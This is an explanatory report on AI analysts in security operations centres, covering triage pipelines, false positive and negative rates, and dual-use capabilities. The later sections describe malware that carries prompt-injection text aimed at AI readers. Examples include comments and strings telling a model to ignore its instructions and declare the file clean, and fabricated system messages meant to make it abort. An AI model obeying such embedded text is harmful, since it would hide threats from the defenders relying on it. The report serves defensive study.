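# AI security tools as defences and as targets: prompt injection, malware submission and automated blocking

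## How AI analysts read files and alerts

An AI analyst is a large language model, together with the software around it, that examines files, logs or alerts for a security team. Large language models are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which also lets them explain a piece of code, label it or write a search query. Security teams use them because suspicious material arrives faster than people can read it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that security analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day and that only a tiny fraction are real break-ins.

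The people who do this work usually belong to a security operations centre (SOC). MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from an American non-profit research organisation, defines the SOC as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. SOC staff spend much of their day on files that may be malware (software built to do harm) and on alerts, the automatic warnings that monitoring systems raise about network activity.

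### A file's path from laptop to response

Suppose an employee downloads a program labelled as an invoice viewer. The laptop's security software does not recognise it and sends a copy to the SOC. This copy is called a sample, which means a suspicious file collected for analysis.

A tool starts with the quickest check. It computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint derived from its bytes, and looks it up in databases of known files such as VirusTotal, which pools the results of many antivirus products. A match with known malware can show within seconds that the file is malicious, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that the file is safe, since changing one byte gives it a new hash.

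An unknown file then goes to static analysis, which examines it without running it. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026) sets out the usual steps for a Windows program. A parser reads the headers, which list the file's sections, entry points and imports (the functions it borrows from the operating system and other libraries). Another tool extracts the strings, which are stretches of readable text such as web addresses, file paths and error messages. A decompiler, such as the free tool Ghidra, turns the machine code back into an approximation of C. A rule-matching tool called capa then identifies capabilities in that code, such as encrypting files or injecting code into another running program.

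None of this evidence proves much on its own. Backup software encrypts files too, and a suspicious string may be in a part of the program that never runs. Malware authors also use packing, which compresses or scrambles a program's contents until it starts, so static tools find little to read.

Dynamic analysis avoids some of these problems by running the sample in a sandbox, an isolated machine that the team can restore afterwards. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) describes a system that runs each sample for 60 seconds while monitoring tools record the processes it starts, the files and settings it changes, and its attempts to reach a simulated internet. An observed action is better evidence than a suspicious string. But the record covers only one minute in one environment, so malware that waits longer, or that detects the sandbox and stays inactive, leaves an innocent-looking log.

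The language model usually enters after these tools have run, and it rarely receives the raw file. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) note in *ALIBI* that the raw bytes of an ordinary commercial program exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The surrounding software therefore selects evidence from the file, and the model sees only that selection. Basciano and colleagues compress each file into a digest of at most 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with no more than 40 quoted strings, and the median digest is 610 tokens. A fuller version adds up to 16 decompiled functions, which the software picks by looking for rare capabilities, calls to sensitive system functions, and closeness to the program's entry points.

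An AI analyst can mistake missing evidence for a clean result. If the decompiler crashes, for example, the empty field can look exactly like one in which the decompiler found nothing bad. Basciano and colleagues therefore do not build a digest when a tool's record is missing, and Choi marks absent sandbox evidence as unavailable.

The AI analyst often returns a verdict, the label an analyst or tool gives an item. The models in Choi's tests can answer benign, suspicious, malicious or unknown, and they attach a confidence figure and a short justification. A person or a preset rule then chooses whether to release the file, quarantine it, delete it, or cut the laptop off from the network. Taking such a step without prior human approval is called automated blocking.

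In security, triage is the first sorting of files or alerts by how urgently they need attention. For files, the hash lookup and a quick reading by a model are both triage. They determine which samples get hours of an expert's time and which get none.

### An alert's path through the log system

The invoice viewer also leaves traces in logs. Laptops, servers and firewalls write a log line for each event, such as a login, a web request or a program starting. A security information and event management (SIEM) system gathers these lines in one place, applies rules and filters to them, and raises an alert when something matches (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025).

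Each alert then goes to SOC tier 1, where somebody closes it or escalates it to more experienced staff. Many alerts are what Tsegai and colleagues call benign triggers, where the rule has matched correctly but the activity is legitimate in that organisation, which only local context reveals. If an administrator account runs a remote-control tool at midnight, the cause may be an intruder or scheduled maintenance. Nobody may well look at an alert again after it is closed, so a wrong closure lets the attack continue unseen.

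Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the documentation for a commercial product, describes how a model can take over this stage. By default, the agent waits five minutes after an alert so that late log entries can arrive. It then assesses the alert and stops if the risk looks low. Otherwise it checks file hashes, network addresses and domain names against Google's threat intelligence and VirusTotal, looks up when the organisation first saw them, and reconstructs the process tree, a record of which program started which. Depending on the results, it runs further searches. An investigation takes about a minute on average, with a limit of 20 minutes. The agent then labels the alert a true or false positive and gives a confidence level and a written explanation.

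A SIEM raises alerts but does not respond to them. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that automated response belongs to a companion type of software known as SOAR. At this stage, the model's label can trigger actions. In the example workflow from Google's *Agentic Automation*, a true positive leads to steps such as isolating the computer or blocking the user. A false positive with high confidence closes the alert, and one with lower confidence goes to a human analyst. The customer also chooses whether the workflow halts or skips the step and continues if the agent fails to produce a result.

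### Summaries, verdicts and agents

How much harm a misled model can do depends on its job. Microsoft's Copilot in Defender includes models with several different jobs. One feature condenses an incident into a timeline with the affected machines. Another explains what a script does and judges whether it is malicious. A separate triage agent works through alerts autonomously and decides which are real attacks.

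Summaries and verdicts are less distinct than the product categories suggest. When an analyst opens a file's page, Microsoft generates a summary that starts with an assessment of the file and also lists its certificates, system calls and strings. Even a summary that doesn't label the file can mislead the analyst by omitting a crucial line.

An AI analyst can label a program directly or list claims about its behaviour for a fixed formula to score. Choi compared the two methods on 1,195 programs, and the plain label was more accurate for all six models tested, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. In the formula, each claim has a category with a set weight and a severity from 1 to 5 with a set multiplier, and the score is the sum of weight times multiplier over all claims. For example, a claim of suspicious system calls (weight 2.2) at severity 4 (multiplier 1.25) adds 2.75, while a sign of legitimacy,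 such as a trusted signature, lowers the score. A team can see which claims contributed most to the score and recompute it later with different weights, but the score doesn't account for anything the model left out of its list.

An agent differs from both in that the model's output selects the next action. The software runs a tool, feeds the result back into the model, and repeats. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes such a system for files. The model calls decompilers, sandboxes and other tools, works through the program function by function, and logs evidence for its final classification. An agent therefore influences which evidence is collected as well as how it is interpreted. Its tools also limit the damage it can do, because an agent that can disconnect computers can act on a wrong conclusion, while one that can only search logs cannot. Microsoft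 tells customers that a qualified analyst should review Copilot's output before any action, particularly containment.

### False positives and false negatives

Suppose a tool scans 100 files, of which 20 are malicious and 80 are harmless, and flags 18 as malicious. Sixteen of the flagged files are malicious, and the other two are harmless files, or false positives. The four malicious files it passed as harmless are false negatives. The false positive rate is 2 out of 80, or 2.5%, and the false negative rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%. Two related measures common in this field are recall, the share of malicious files that the tool flags (16 of 20, or 80%), and precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious (16 of 18, or about 89%).

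A tool can score very well on one measure and poorly on another. In August 2025, Microsoft reported that Project Ire had caught 83% of the malicious files in a set of Windows drivers and flagged only 2% of the harmless ones. On nearly 4,000 harder files that no other automated tool at the company could classify, it flagged 4% of the harmless files but caught only about a quarter of the malware. Even with a false positive rate that low, most of the flagged files would be harmless if malware were rare enough.

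A "false positive" label from Google's agent means that the detection rule raised an alarm over harmless activity. If that label is wrong, the agent has produced a false negative.

Tsegai and colleagues counted such mistakes on 1,247 alerts from a recorded, simulated attack, of which 225 were attack-related and 1,022 benign. They gave GPT-4.1, now an old model, search access to the logs and tested five ways of organising its work. The best arrangement still dismissed 91 of the 225 attack alerts. Empty searches were a large part of the problem. Under one arrangement, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. In effect, it treated a failed search as evidence that the alert was harmless, the same error that a crashed decompiler can cause when a model analyses files.

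The researchers then built a system in which separate agents challenge and judge each proposed decision, and closing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. That version missed seven attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. The drop is impressive, but two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, so the result covers a fairly narrow range of attacks.

### Instructions and data in one stream

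These errors can happen by accident, but the way material reaches the model also lets an attacker try to cause them.

The analysis prompt printed in *MalCVE* (2025), a system that reads decompiled malware, is typical. It starts with an instruction to act as a malware analyst, followed by a list of what to return (a verdict, a summary, indicators of compromise and so on) and then the decompiled code. The model receives all of this as a single run of text, although a human reader would see at once where the instructions end and the suspect code begins.

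In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares language models with databases. A database engine can keep commands and stored data apart by design, so a properly written query never executes what a stranger typed into a form. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can label a passage as data and train models to give such passages less authority, but the underlying technology still has no inherent distinction between instructions and data. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve this problem.

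In a prompt injection attack, someone supplies text that makes the model depart from its developer's instructions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes two forms. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's user and enters the text. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in material that the model will read later, such as a web page or document. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the application.

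A malware author is in much the same position as that applicant. The author has no account on the SOC's systems and never sees the prompt, but knows that somebody will examine the file. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites several real samples that already carry text aimed at AI readers. Choi's system marks strings, commands and decompiled code as untrusted and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them. This makes the model less likely to obey such instructions, but does not help it determine whether a statement in the file is true.

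### What an attacker can write

On both paths, it is useful to know who controlled the content of a piece of evidence. Santos-Grueiro separates this from the question of who made the record. A trustworthy monitoring tool can accurately log that a program ran a command, even when the malware's author wrote every word of that command. The log is good evidence of what the program did, but the command's wording deserves no more trust than any other text from the sample.

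*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists the log fields that an outsider can fill without a password. They include the web address requested, the user agent (the text by which a browser identifies itself), the data sent with a request, the domain name looked up, and the username in a login attempt. Even a failed login puts the attacker's chosen username in the log.

| Evidence the model may receive | What the attacker can write |
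|---|---|
| File hash | No text, but any edit to the file produces a new hash |
| File name, version details, timestamps | All of it |
| Imports | The list, within the limits of what the program needs to run; packing can hide entries |
| Strings | All of them |
| Decompiled code | The code itself and any text inside it |
| Sandbox record | File names, web addresses and commands that appear in the logged events |
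| Web, domain-name and login logs | Requested address, user agent, submitted data, domain name, attempted username |
| Alert's rule number, time and sensor name | Nothing, unless the attacker has broken into the logging system |

Text extracted from a file does not become more trustworthy by passing through several tools. One sentence stored in a program can appear in the string list, the decompiled code and a tool's report. A model that counts these as three independent pieces of evidence is mistaken, because all three repeat the same author's text.

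## Why adoption brings both better defence and more to attack

People who call AI security tools "dual use" can mean two things. Some mean that a capability that helps defenders also helps attackers. For example, a model that can explain how a piece of malware works may also help somebody write malware. Others mean that attackers can target the tool itself. This report uses "dual use" only in the first sense. A tool that attackers can target adds to the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can supply input to a system or otherwise affect it.

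A company that fears misuse of its model can restrict who uses it, but this doesn't protect a SOC whose tool reads hostile files. The attacker doesn't need an account with the model's provider, because the SOC itself gives the attacker's file to the model.

### Three tools compared

A vulnerability finder searches software for security flaws. It is highly dual-use, because maintainers can use its findings to fix the software and intruders can use them to break in. The tool itself is much less exposed to attack when a company runs it on its own code, because the company's staff wrote most of what it reads. Attackers may still be able to reach it through outside contributions and borrowed libraries, and the list of unfixed flaws is worth stealing.

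A malware summariser has little value to the author of a malicious program, who already knows what it does, except as a way to check how suspicious the program looks. But almost everything the summariser reads comes from that author. If he manipulates the output, the result is a bad summary, and the harm depends on who believes it.

An attacker gains little from owning a copy of an agent that can change firewall rules, even if the underlying general model has strong offensive capabilities. The copy running in an organisation's security operations centre (SOC) is a more useful target because it reads logs that contain outsiders' text and can block traffic without human approval. An attacker might want it to leave a hostile address open, or to block an address that the organisation depends on, such as its payroll provider's.

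### What defenders have gained

The gains in classifying files depend heavily on how hard the files are. Project Ire did well on Windows drivers but missed most of the malware in a harder set of files that Microsoft's other tools could not classify. Files it flagged were usually malicious, with a precision of 0.98 on the drivers and 0.89 on the harder set. The files in the harder set all dated from after the underlying models were trained, so memorisation can't explain the result. Microsoft also credits Ire with the company's first case strong enough to justify automatically blocking a particular malware sample from an advanced hacking group.

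That precision would be lower on an ordinary stream of files. The published rates together imply that slightly more than half of the hard files were malicious. If only 1% had been malicious, then at the same recall and false positive rate, about 6 in 100 flagged files would have been malicious, instead of 89.

Newer tests suggest fast progress, though they measure different things. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) gave models sandbox reports on real malware and asked 609 multiple-choice questions about them. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and the models got 23% to 34% of the questions right. Models trained to reason at length did not show the large advantage they have in mathematics and coding. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 80.51% on medium-difficulty malware tasks, while some other models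 scored below 50%.

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test in August 2026. Public malware and open-source programs may already be in a model's training data, so the researchers had experts write 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 17,000 lines of code, and compiled them into 262 files, many with protections against analysis. In the malware tasks, an agent has to undo the effects of a synthetic malicious program without destroying the user's own data. Under public conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of the graded files and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%. With safeguards off and no spending limit, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% in at least one of four attempts. However, an analyst who receives four conflicting answers still has to work out which one is right, and the researchers found that models are not yet reliable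 at this.

A SOC also needs to know whether the tool improves its analysts' work. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) had outside participants summarise an incident, analyse a script, write a report and choose a response. Those with Microsoft's assistant were faster and more accurate. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate* reports that people new to the profession were 44% more accurate and 26% faster with it.

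The most informative trial concerns phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or plant malware. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups, which all sorted queues of 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. The first group worked unaided. The second saw the emails in an order chosen by Microsoft's AI agent, along with the agent's verdicts and reasons. The third got the same ordering but did not know that an AI was involved. Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 77% higher.

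Both figures depend on the agent making no mistakes, as was the case for the 93 emails in the collection. They also depend on nobody reading the emails it judges harmless, which accounts for 83% of the speed gain. When Bono assumed 80% precision and recall instead, the F1 gain fell to 48% and the share of malicious emails caught was statistically no different from that of unaided analysts. With a higher share of malicious emails as well, the speed gain fell to 3.1 times. So the agent saves a great deal of time, but the evidence that it catches more attacks is much weaker. Microsoft (2026) describes the randomised studies behind its phishing agent as independent, though Bono works at Microsoft.

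Other studies find time savings too, but their designs are weaker. Yusifbayli (2025), in *Use of AI-based security tool assistance for improving the technical analysis*, compared 42 manual investigations by nine analysts with 42 that the same analysts did with Security Copilot. Total time fell from 1,140 minutes to 469, or from about 27 minutes per incident to 11. The thesis measured accuracy only by asking the analysts, so some of the time savings may have come from less accurate work that it could not detect. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) used records from working SOCs and found that adopting Copilot was associated with a 30.13% drop in the average time to resolve an incident. It could not rule out other causes, such as adopters also improving their procedures.

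*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months inside a university's security operations centre, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts. They built an agent that gathers evidence for an alert and drafts the report but leaves the decision to a person. Analysts reused its output in more than 90% of cases. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time per ticket, although this estimate relies on analysts' own reports of how long the manual work takes.

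### Skills that help both sides

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested many of the same models on attack and defence. The attack tasks were 39 hacking puzzles that required the model to extract a hidden string from a target. The defence tasks were 31 questions about two recorded intrusions, which the model investigated by searching logs. GPT-5.5 did better on attack, solving 94.1% of the puzzles to Claude Opus 4.8's 76.2%, but Claude Opus 4.8 did better on defence, earning 93.9% of the points to GPT-5.5's 81.0%. Both models are plainly useful to attackers and defenders.

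Extra spending also raised scores more in attack than in defence, at least for one cheap model. Raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per puzzle lifted DeepSeek v4 Flash's attack score from 76.1% to 86.4%. On defence, doubling its limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The defence scores call for some caution because the questions date from 2017 and several models could answer many of them from memory, without using the logs.

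Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of dual use so far. In April 2026 the company gave it only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar models. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main concern behind this restriction was the model's ability to build exploits, which are methods of turning flaws into unauthorised access, and combine them into complete attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) watched the model carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks when told to do so.

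*Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by late May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model classified 6,202 reported flaws as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be both real and as serious as claimed. Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, of which 75 had been patched.

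Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, objects in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic withheld the details. The patch count alone is not very damning, because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. His complaint about secrecy is stronger, because outsiders cannot check the totals without the details, even if there is a good reason to withhold them.

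Schneier also denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, partly supports him. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit building, and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). For finding flaws, it could not separate the effect of the model's skill from the effect of funding. Serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations were 262% above the 2025 baseline in May, but Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in usage credits. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

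False alarms take up the time of the people who write the patches. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks saw a false positive rate of about 30% with Mythos Preview and two other models. The rate fell as the company adapted the models to its own systems.

An attacker can use a flaw the day he finds it, but a defender gains nothing until somebody has written a patch and users have installed it. For that reason, *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay by a co-author of Epoch AI's review, predicts a rough period in 2026 and 2027 while patches lag behind, though it expects flaw-finding to favour defence in the long run. It expects exploit building to favour attackers, except in one defensive use. These directions seem right to me, but how rough the period gets depends mostly on how fast people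 patch, which no benchmark of the models measures.

### AI-linked malware outside the laboratory

Attackers' actual use of AI is harder to measure than their ability to use it. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware samples with some link to AI and searched for them in records from customers' computers. It found only 12 of them (3%). Most of the rest were demonstrations by researchers, files that companies had used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI brand name attached. The company's products blocked all 12 using the methods that catch other malware.

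Seven of the 12 files were variants of one ransomware family, FunkSec, compiled within six days of each other. Unit 42 takes that pace as a sign that a language model helped to write them. The link to AI is weak for some of the others. One file was included because it had circulated alongside lures that used AI brand names.

The study is decent evidence that public collections of "AI malware" exaggerate how much of it reaches victims, but much weaker evidence about how often attackers use AI. If a criminal writes malware with a model's help and leaves no trace of that help, the sample is not among the 405. The study also counts distinct files rather than attacks, and one of the 12 files, a fake recipe application, appeared at more than 50 organisations.

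A bigger problem is that the records from customers' computers stop in June 2025, more than a year before publication and well before Mythos Preview. They cannot include any sample that first appeared after that date, however widely it later spread. The study also concerns malware that AI helped to make or advertise, so it does not measure how much malware is designed to mislead an AI analyst.

### How the tool itself becomes a target

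The argument that deployment adds to the attack surface has three premises:

1. The tool reads text that an attacker wrote.
2. The model does not reliably separate that text from its instructions.
3. The tool influences somebody's decisions, or has permission to act.

If all three hold, deploying the tool gives attackers a route that they did not have before.

A tool that examines malware will almost certainly read text written by an attacker, and a tool that reads web or login logs is nearly as likely to. A vulnerability finder working on in-house code is the least likely to.

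Language models are weak at separating text from instructions because of how they work, as David C's comparison with databases explains, and some malware authors have already tried to exploit this. An attacker may not need to give the model an instruction at all. Spence and colleagues found that ordinary compiler optimisation, which makes code much harder for people to follow, barely affected AI agents, whereas removing the names of functions and variables badly hurt their performance. This suggests that the agents rely more on names, which a malware author chooses, than on the program's instructions. The researchers deleted names rather than falsifying them, so their result doesn't show how easily a false name would deceive an agent.

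The best evidence on influence over decisions comes from the phishing trial. Bono changed the agent's verdict on some malicious emails to harmless and attached a plausible reason. Analysts who saw these verdicts missed 46% of the emails, while analysts working unaided missed 17%. Changing verdicts from harmless to malicious made no significant difference, so the analysts were less careful when the agent marked an email as safe, rather than accepting every verdict. That is the mistake an attacker would most want them to make.

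These tools also have broad influence. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) describes a system that was already producing millions of recommendations a week for analysts. But a team can choose what permissions a tool has. Banstola and colleagues gave their agent a fixed set of read-only functions, so a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but does not change the SOC's systems.

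An AI security tool can give attackers an extra route, but this does not necessarily mean that more attacks will succeed, since the tool may close off more routes than it opens. The argument also applies to a deployment rather than a model, because the same model can be harmless in one SOC and dangerous in another, depending on what it reads and what its output triggers.

### Better models and older attacks

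One reply is that models are improving so quickly that the problem will solve itself, and some evidence supports this. The protections that Spence and colleagues added cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6, but GPT-6 Astra largely kept its score, and its cost per point was only about one and a half times as high. Protections that defeat one generation of models may well fail against the next.

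A model can improve at analysing ordinary malware without improving as much at resisting text written to mislead it. Even a low failure rate helps an attacker who can keep trying. If each variant of a malicious file had an independent 1% chance of fooling the tool, an attacker who sent 100 variants would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since variants that rely on the same trick tend to fail together, but attackers can often practise on a commercial model before they send anything. Teams also tend to give a tool more permissions as they come to trust it, so each failure may do more damage even as failures become rarer.

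Another reply, which history supports, is that security software has always been attackable. In 2016 Tavis Ormandy, of Google's Project Zero, reported serious flaws in Symantec's antivirus products. Some were in the parsers, the code that takes files apart so that the scanner can inspect them. Because the products scanned incoming files automatically, an attacker could exploit these flaws by emailing someone a file, even if the recipient never opened it. On Windows, some of the vulnerable code ran in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system.

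A closer precedent came in 2019, when researchers at Skylight Cyber bypassed Cylance, an antivirus product that used machine learning to judge files. They found that its model was strongly biased towards one harmless program. Adding text from that program to a malicious file often made the model classify the file as safe, although it still did the same damage.

Security tools were attackable before they used AI, and in one respect the older flaws were worse. A parser bug could give an attacker control of the whole machine, while a misled summariser can only produce a misleading summary. But the newer flaws are harder to fix. A vendor can correct the lines of code that cause a parser bug. Cylance's weakness lay in what its model had learned, and a language model has learned from far more text, so nobody can list its misleading associations in advance.

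An AI analyst adds its own weaknesses to those of the decompilers, unpackers and sandboxes it depends on. These older tools still have to process the hostile file before the model receives any of it, so they remain open to attack.

### When the gain disappears

Whether an AI analyst is worth having depends partly on how much of the malware it examines was written to fool it. In an invented example, a SOC receives 1,000 malicious files. Its existing tools catch 80% of them, whether or not they were written to fool AI analysts. An AI analyst that replaces those tools catches 90% of ordinary malware but only 40% of malware written to fool it.

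| Share written to fool the AI analyst | Caught by existing tools | Caught by the AI analyst | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | 900 | +100 |
| 5% | 800 | 875 | +75 |
| 20% | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| 40% | 800 | 700 | −100 |

The gain disappears when 20% of the malware is written to fool the AI analyst. If the analyst gains *g* percentage points on ordinary malware and loses *l* points on malware written to fool it, the break-even share is *g* / (*g* + *l*), which here is 10 / (10 + 40).

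This calculation treats every missed file as equally harmful, which probably overstates the tool's benefit. An attacker who studies a SOC's defences first is likely to do more damage than one who sends the same file to a million addresses. If missing a tailored file does five times as much damage as missing an ordinary one, the break-even share becomes 10 / (10 + 5 × 40), or just under 5%. The calculation also leaves out false positives and analysts' time. The time savings could justify the tool even where it catches slightly less.

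Bono's trial provides measured numbers for a rough version of the same calculation. When the agent correctly judged an email malicious, analysts who saw its verdict caught 88% of such emails and unaided analysts caught 82%, a gain of 6 points. When it wrongly judged a malicious email harmless, its users did 29 points worse than unaided analysts. The break-even share is therefore 6 / (6 + 29), or about 17%. If the agent mislabelled more than that share of malicious emails, its users would catch fewer overall than unaided analysts. The 6-point gain was not statistically significant, so the true threshold could be much lower or higher. Still, Microsoft's internal measurements put the agent's recall at around 80%, so it misses about 20% of malicious emails even when nobody is trying to fool it. When analysts read the whole queue, the agent's error rate may already be above the threshold without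 an attack.

The share of malware written to fool AI analysts is probably small today, though I know of no good measurement of it. It will grow as more SOCs adopt AI analysts, because few attackers will bother to target a tool that few SOCs use. A tool that brings a clear gain in its first year may therefore bring a smaller one later, even if the tool itself gets no worse.

A SOC can avoid the threshold by keeping its existing tools and not letting the AI analyst dismiss their alarms. In the example, the SOC would then catch at least 80% of the tailored malware however badly the model did, and anything the model caught that the other tools missed would add to that. The queue would be longer, because the model could no longer clear false alarms, which is the job the team wanted it for.

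## Instructions hidden in malware for AI readers

A malware author who expects an AI model to analyse a file can hide instructions for the model in it. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, and the added text plays no part in what the program does.

Text is "irrelevant" here if replacing it with gibberish wouldn't change what the program does on a victim's computer. It is "direct" if its author wants the model to follow it, for example by skipping the analysis or reporting that the file is clean. A cover story instead gives the model false information and lets it draw its own conclusion. Text meant to trigger a safety classifier, like the code comment in ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), works if the model declines the task, even if it follows no instructions in the text.

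Real samples often combine instructions with false statements. In a comment at the top of FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, the author told AI readers that the file needed no analysis and only generated prime numbers. The script contains no code that generates them. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a survey for Cisco's research group Talos, Fetterman (2026) counts FRUITSHELL as the first malware of this type.

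### How injection differs from older tricks

Malware authors have long used obfuscation, which hides evidence, and sandbox evasion, in which a program changes its behaviour when it detects that it is being watched. Prompt injection instead targets how the model interprets the evidence, so the malicious code can be in plain view and can run normally in a sandbox.

One sample contains all three. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a Windows program whose author named it Skynet:

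| Technique | What it affects | How Skynet uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | The evidence that tools can extract | Encrypts most of its strings |
| Sandbox evasion | The program's behaviour under observation | Looks for signs of a virtual machine before continuing |
| Prompt injection | The model's interpretation of the evidence | Includes text ordering the model to report no malware |

Obfuscation and prompt injection need different defences. A better unpacker helps against obfuscation but not against injection, and it may expose more of the attacker's text to the model. The two techniques also conflict, because injection works only if the model reads the injected text. An author who packs an entire program therefore hides the instructions from any AI analyst that relies on static tools.

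Where the text can go depends on the type of file. Scripts reach the victim as source code, so the text can go in a comment. Compilers discard comments when they turn source code into machine code, so in a compiled program the text has to be stored as a string.

### The documented samples

The package eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 is on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. It is disguised as an add-on for ESLint, a tool that checks code for mistakes. When a developer installs it, it collects the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, and sends them to the attacker. In 2025 the security company Koi found a line in version 1.2.1 that the rest of the package doesn't use. In it, the author told the reader to forget what it knew and claimed that the code was legitimate and tested.

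The intent is clear, but Koi doesn't know whether the text ever fooled a security tool. Ordinary neglect is enough to explain why the package survived, so its survival isn't evidence that the text worked. An open-source security project flagged version 1.1.6 as malicious in February 2024. Vulnerability databases listed that version but not later ones, including 1.2.1, and npm never removed the package, which was approaching 17,000 downloads.

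Skynet became known after someone uploaded it anonymously to VirusTotal in early June 2025. In text embedded in the malware, its author told AI models to drop their instructions, take on a different task and answer that they had found no malware. Check Point Research gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and then to GPT-4.1. Both models continued their analysis without following the author's orders.

That is direct evidence that the text failed, but only against two models that are now old, and the researchers considered the text badly written. The author's purpose is also less clear than the wording suggests. The program seems half-finished, since it prints the files it collects to the screen instead of sending them anywhere and sets up resources it never uses. It may have been an experiment, and the researchers say they can only speculate about the motive.

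The purpose of the sample in SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) is much clearer. It is a Mac backdoor that gives its operators a command line and can steal browser data and the file where macOS keeps saved passwords. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, links it with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea.

Gaslight contains a 3.5 KB block of 38 fabricated system messages. The block imitates the markers that analysis software uses to separate its own instructions from a sample's contents. A model that mistakes the imitation for real markers may treat the sample as finished and the messages as coming from the software. The messages report expired credentials, a lack of memory, a full disk and repeated operation failures, and include false security warnings. SentinelLABS believes that the malware's author wanted the model to abandon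 the analysis, cut it short or refuse to do it.

Gaslight aims to make the analysis abort, which leaves a gap that somebody can notice, whereas Skynet aims for a false "benign" verdict, which looks like finished work. The gap helps the defender only if the software reports it as a failure. If the software treats missing evidence as a clean result, an aborted analysis has the same effect as a false "benign" verdict.

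The report on Gaslight shows only that the messages were intended to manipulate AI models. The researchers examined the program without running it and describe no test of the messages on a model. They note that the static engines on VirusTotal still missed the file on 23 June, a month after its upload, but this doesn't show that the injection worked, because a conventional engine that matches byte patterns has no instructions for the messages to override.

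The practice has spread since FRUITSHELL. Fetterman traced it through 84 samples in four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. FRUITSHELL's comment also appeared word for word in nine other scripts, by at least four actors. This shows that attackers expect AI analysts to read their files. The copying is weak evidence that the comment works, because adding it takes little effort and the people who copied it may never have checked whether it does.

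Some later samples are more elaborate. In the Talos newsletter *Making sure the checks get printed*, Cadieux (2026) mentions text aimed at specific language models. He also mentions MANTLEMAZE, a malware family that combines prompt injection with an attack on the victim's security software from inside the operating system's kernel. Such malware has a good chance of doing damage even if the injected text doesn't mislead any AI tool.

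### What happens when models read the text

In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Cadieux gives the same figure for the techniques in general, which overstates their reliability, since the average across all of them should be lower. Still, a tool that a free trick can mislead in about a third of runs is unsafe to rely on if nothing else checks its work.

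Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026), researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US military university, studied how far a deliberate attacker could mislead a language model that analyses software. In *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, they connected a model to the decompiler Ghidra and gave it four small, harmless programs with injected text meant to make it describe a different program. To find effective wording, they used an automated search that tried many versions, kept the ones that made the desired answer more likely, and recombined them.

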